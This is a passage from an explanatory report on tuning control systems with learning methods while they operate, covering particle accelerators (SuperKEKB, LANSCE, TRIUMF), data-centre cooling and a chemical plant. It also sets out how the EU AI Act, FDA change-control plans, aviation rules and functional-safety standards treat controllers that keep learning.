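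More preparation was possible at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE) in the United States. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tuned the strength and timing of the radio waves that accelerate the particles. They trained one Gaussian process on 2,000 simulated settings and, during tuning, a second on the difference between simulation and measurement. They started with Bayesian optimisation, then switched to extremum seeking to follow the machine's drift.

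Before the live tests, the researchers compared several methods in simulation. Nelder–Mead search seemed to improve fastest, but it made much larger changes than the step-limited methods, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation made larger changes still. A ranking by final performance alone would have favoured a method unsuitable for the real machine. On the accelerator, the researchers capped each step at 0.05 degrees of phase and 0.02% of amplitude, well below the limit of 0.2 used for both in simulation. Beam losses at the end of the accelerator fell by about 25%.

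Another approach is to compute most of the settings from a model. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) used a digital twin at TRIUMF, a Canadian accelerator laboratory, to set the optics, which focus the beam. They then used Bayesian optimisation to adjust only the steering.

| Accelerator | Prepared offline | Explored live | Limits | Result |
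|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperKEKB | Size of the search region, from operators' experience | 3 injection parameters | Small regions and gradual magnet changes | Efficiency up by as much as 32% |
| LANSCE | Model from simulated and historical data | Radio-frequency settings | Capped steps and a narrow overall range | About 25% lower losses |
| TRIUMF | Optics, from a digital twin | Steering | Device bounds, slew-rate limits and loss interlocks | 4 to 6 times fewer iterations than tuning both live |

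The results aren't comparable because each study measures something different, but they show that researchers can tune a valuable machine during operation if they keep the changes small. However, an accelerator's operators can usually stop the beam when something goes wrong, while an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

### Cooling systems and chemical plants

The evidence for data centres is harder to judge. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts a 2016 report that neural-network recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40%, and notes later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 deployment in which offline reinforcement learning cut energy use in a working data centre by 14% to 21%. This method trains on existing records, so the plant doesn't have to run exploratory trials first.

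*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on two live experiments with the building-management company Trane Technologies, published in 2022, rather than on Google's data centres, which it does not count as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. One experiment was at a university's chiller plant and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both used A/B tests, which compare the new controller with the existing one in live operation. The controller could guarantee that its own commands would stay within their limits, but it could only predict whether sensor readings would stay within theirs. The energy savings were about 9% and 13%.

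Such savings may not last. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and that simplified load assumptions inflate simulated savings. Published results also come mostly from teams whose systems worked, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes deploying a new controller gradually but doesn't report having done so. Engineers would train the controller in simulation, test it with real control hardware and then run it in "shadow mode", where it calculates commands from live data but the plant doesn't carry them out. Operators would compare the logged commands with those of the existing controller before the new one took over in phases.

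Shadow mode carries almost no risk, but it can't show how the plant would respond to the new controller. On the small plant, a shadow controller with k = 2.2 would propose commands 4.4 times as large as the incumbent's. The logged deviations would still look normal because the incumbent is controlling the plant, so the test would not reveal that k = 2.2 is unstable.

The best-known example in the chemical industry is a distillation column at a JSR plant in Japan. JSR and the control-system maker Yokogawa announced in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run it for 35 days. Their announcement is weaker evidence than a published comparison with the column's previous controller under the same conditions would be.

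### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A learning controller can be high-risk as a safety component of certain products, or of infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set new dates for the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

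The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". A tuner that lowers an office building's cooling bill normally wouldn't count. A tuner that could destabilise the cooling of a chemical reactor probably would, even if its only purpose were to save energy.

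High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a system "shall undergo a new conformity assessment procedure" after a substantial modification. Systems that continue to learn don't need a new assessment for changes that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

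For a tuner, the documentation could specify the parameters, their permitted ranges, the search method, the guard and the acceptance test. Retuning the small plant's gain between 0.3 and 1.5 might then count as a predetermined change, but adding an integral term or widening the range probably wouldn't. Official standards so far provide little guidance on these details. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

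The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, where biased outputs influence later inputs. The interrupted trial at k = 0 could start such a loop if the search wrongly classified that gain as safe and based later choices on it. The article names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, and these could include a fallback controller.

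Systems in service before the new dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a learning tuner to an old controller could well be such a change. Providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Machinery and aviation follow their own laws. For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on feedback loops, but need not reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for predetermined changes. A machine builder therefore can't assume that the exception will apply to machinery.

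### Medical devices, aviation and functional safety

US law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI-enabled software, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that wanted to retune an insulin pump's controller would have to define the permitted changes and the tests before approval.

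Aviation regulators have been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that stay fixed in operation, and the agency did not accept applications that learn during operation at that stage. An aircraft manufacturer could still use flight data on the ground to find better gains, then seek approval for the new fixed version.

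Functional-safety standards apply to equipment that prevents accidents, such as an automatic shutdown system. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard, someone with authority must approve a change to such equipment. Engineers must analyse the change's effect on safety and repeat the affected tests before the equipment returns to service. IEC 61511 sets similar rules for the process industries.

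A search that changes a safety function after every trial can hardly meet these requirements. The practical solution is to let the tuner adjust only the ordinary control loop and keep the shutdown system separate, with settings the tuner can't change. The engineer still has to check that the new gains don't invalidate the assumptions behind the shutdown system. For example, a shutdown limit may be safe only if the plant approaches it slowly, and a more aggressive controller could drive the plant past it too fast for the valves to close in time.
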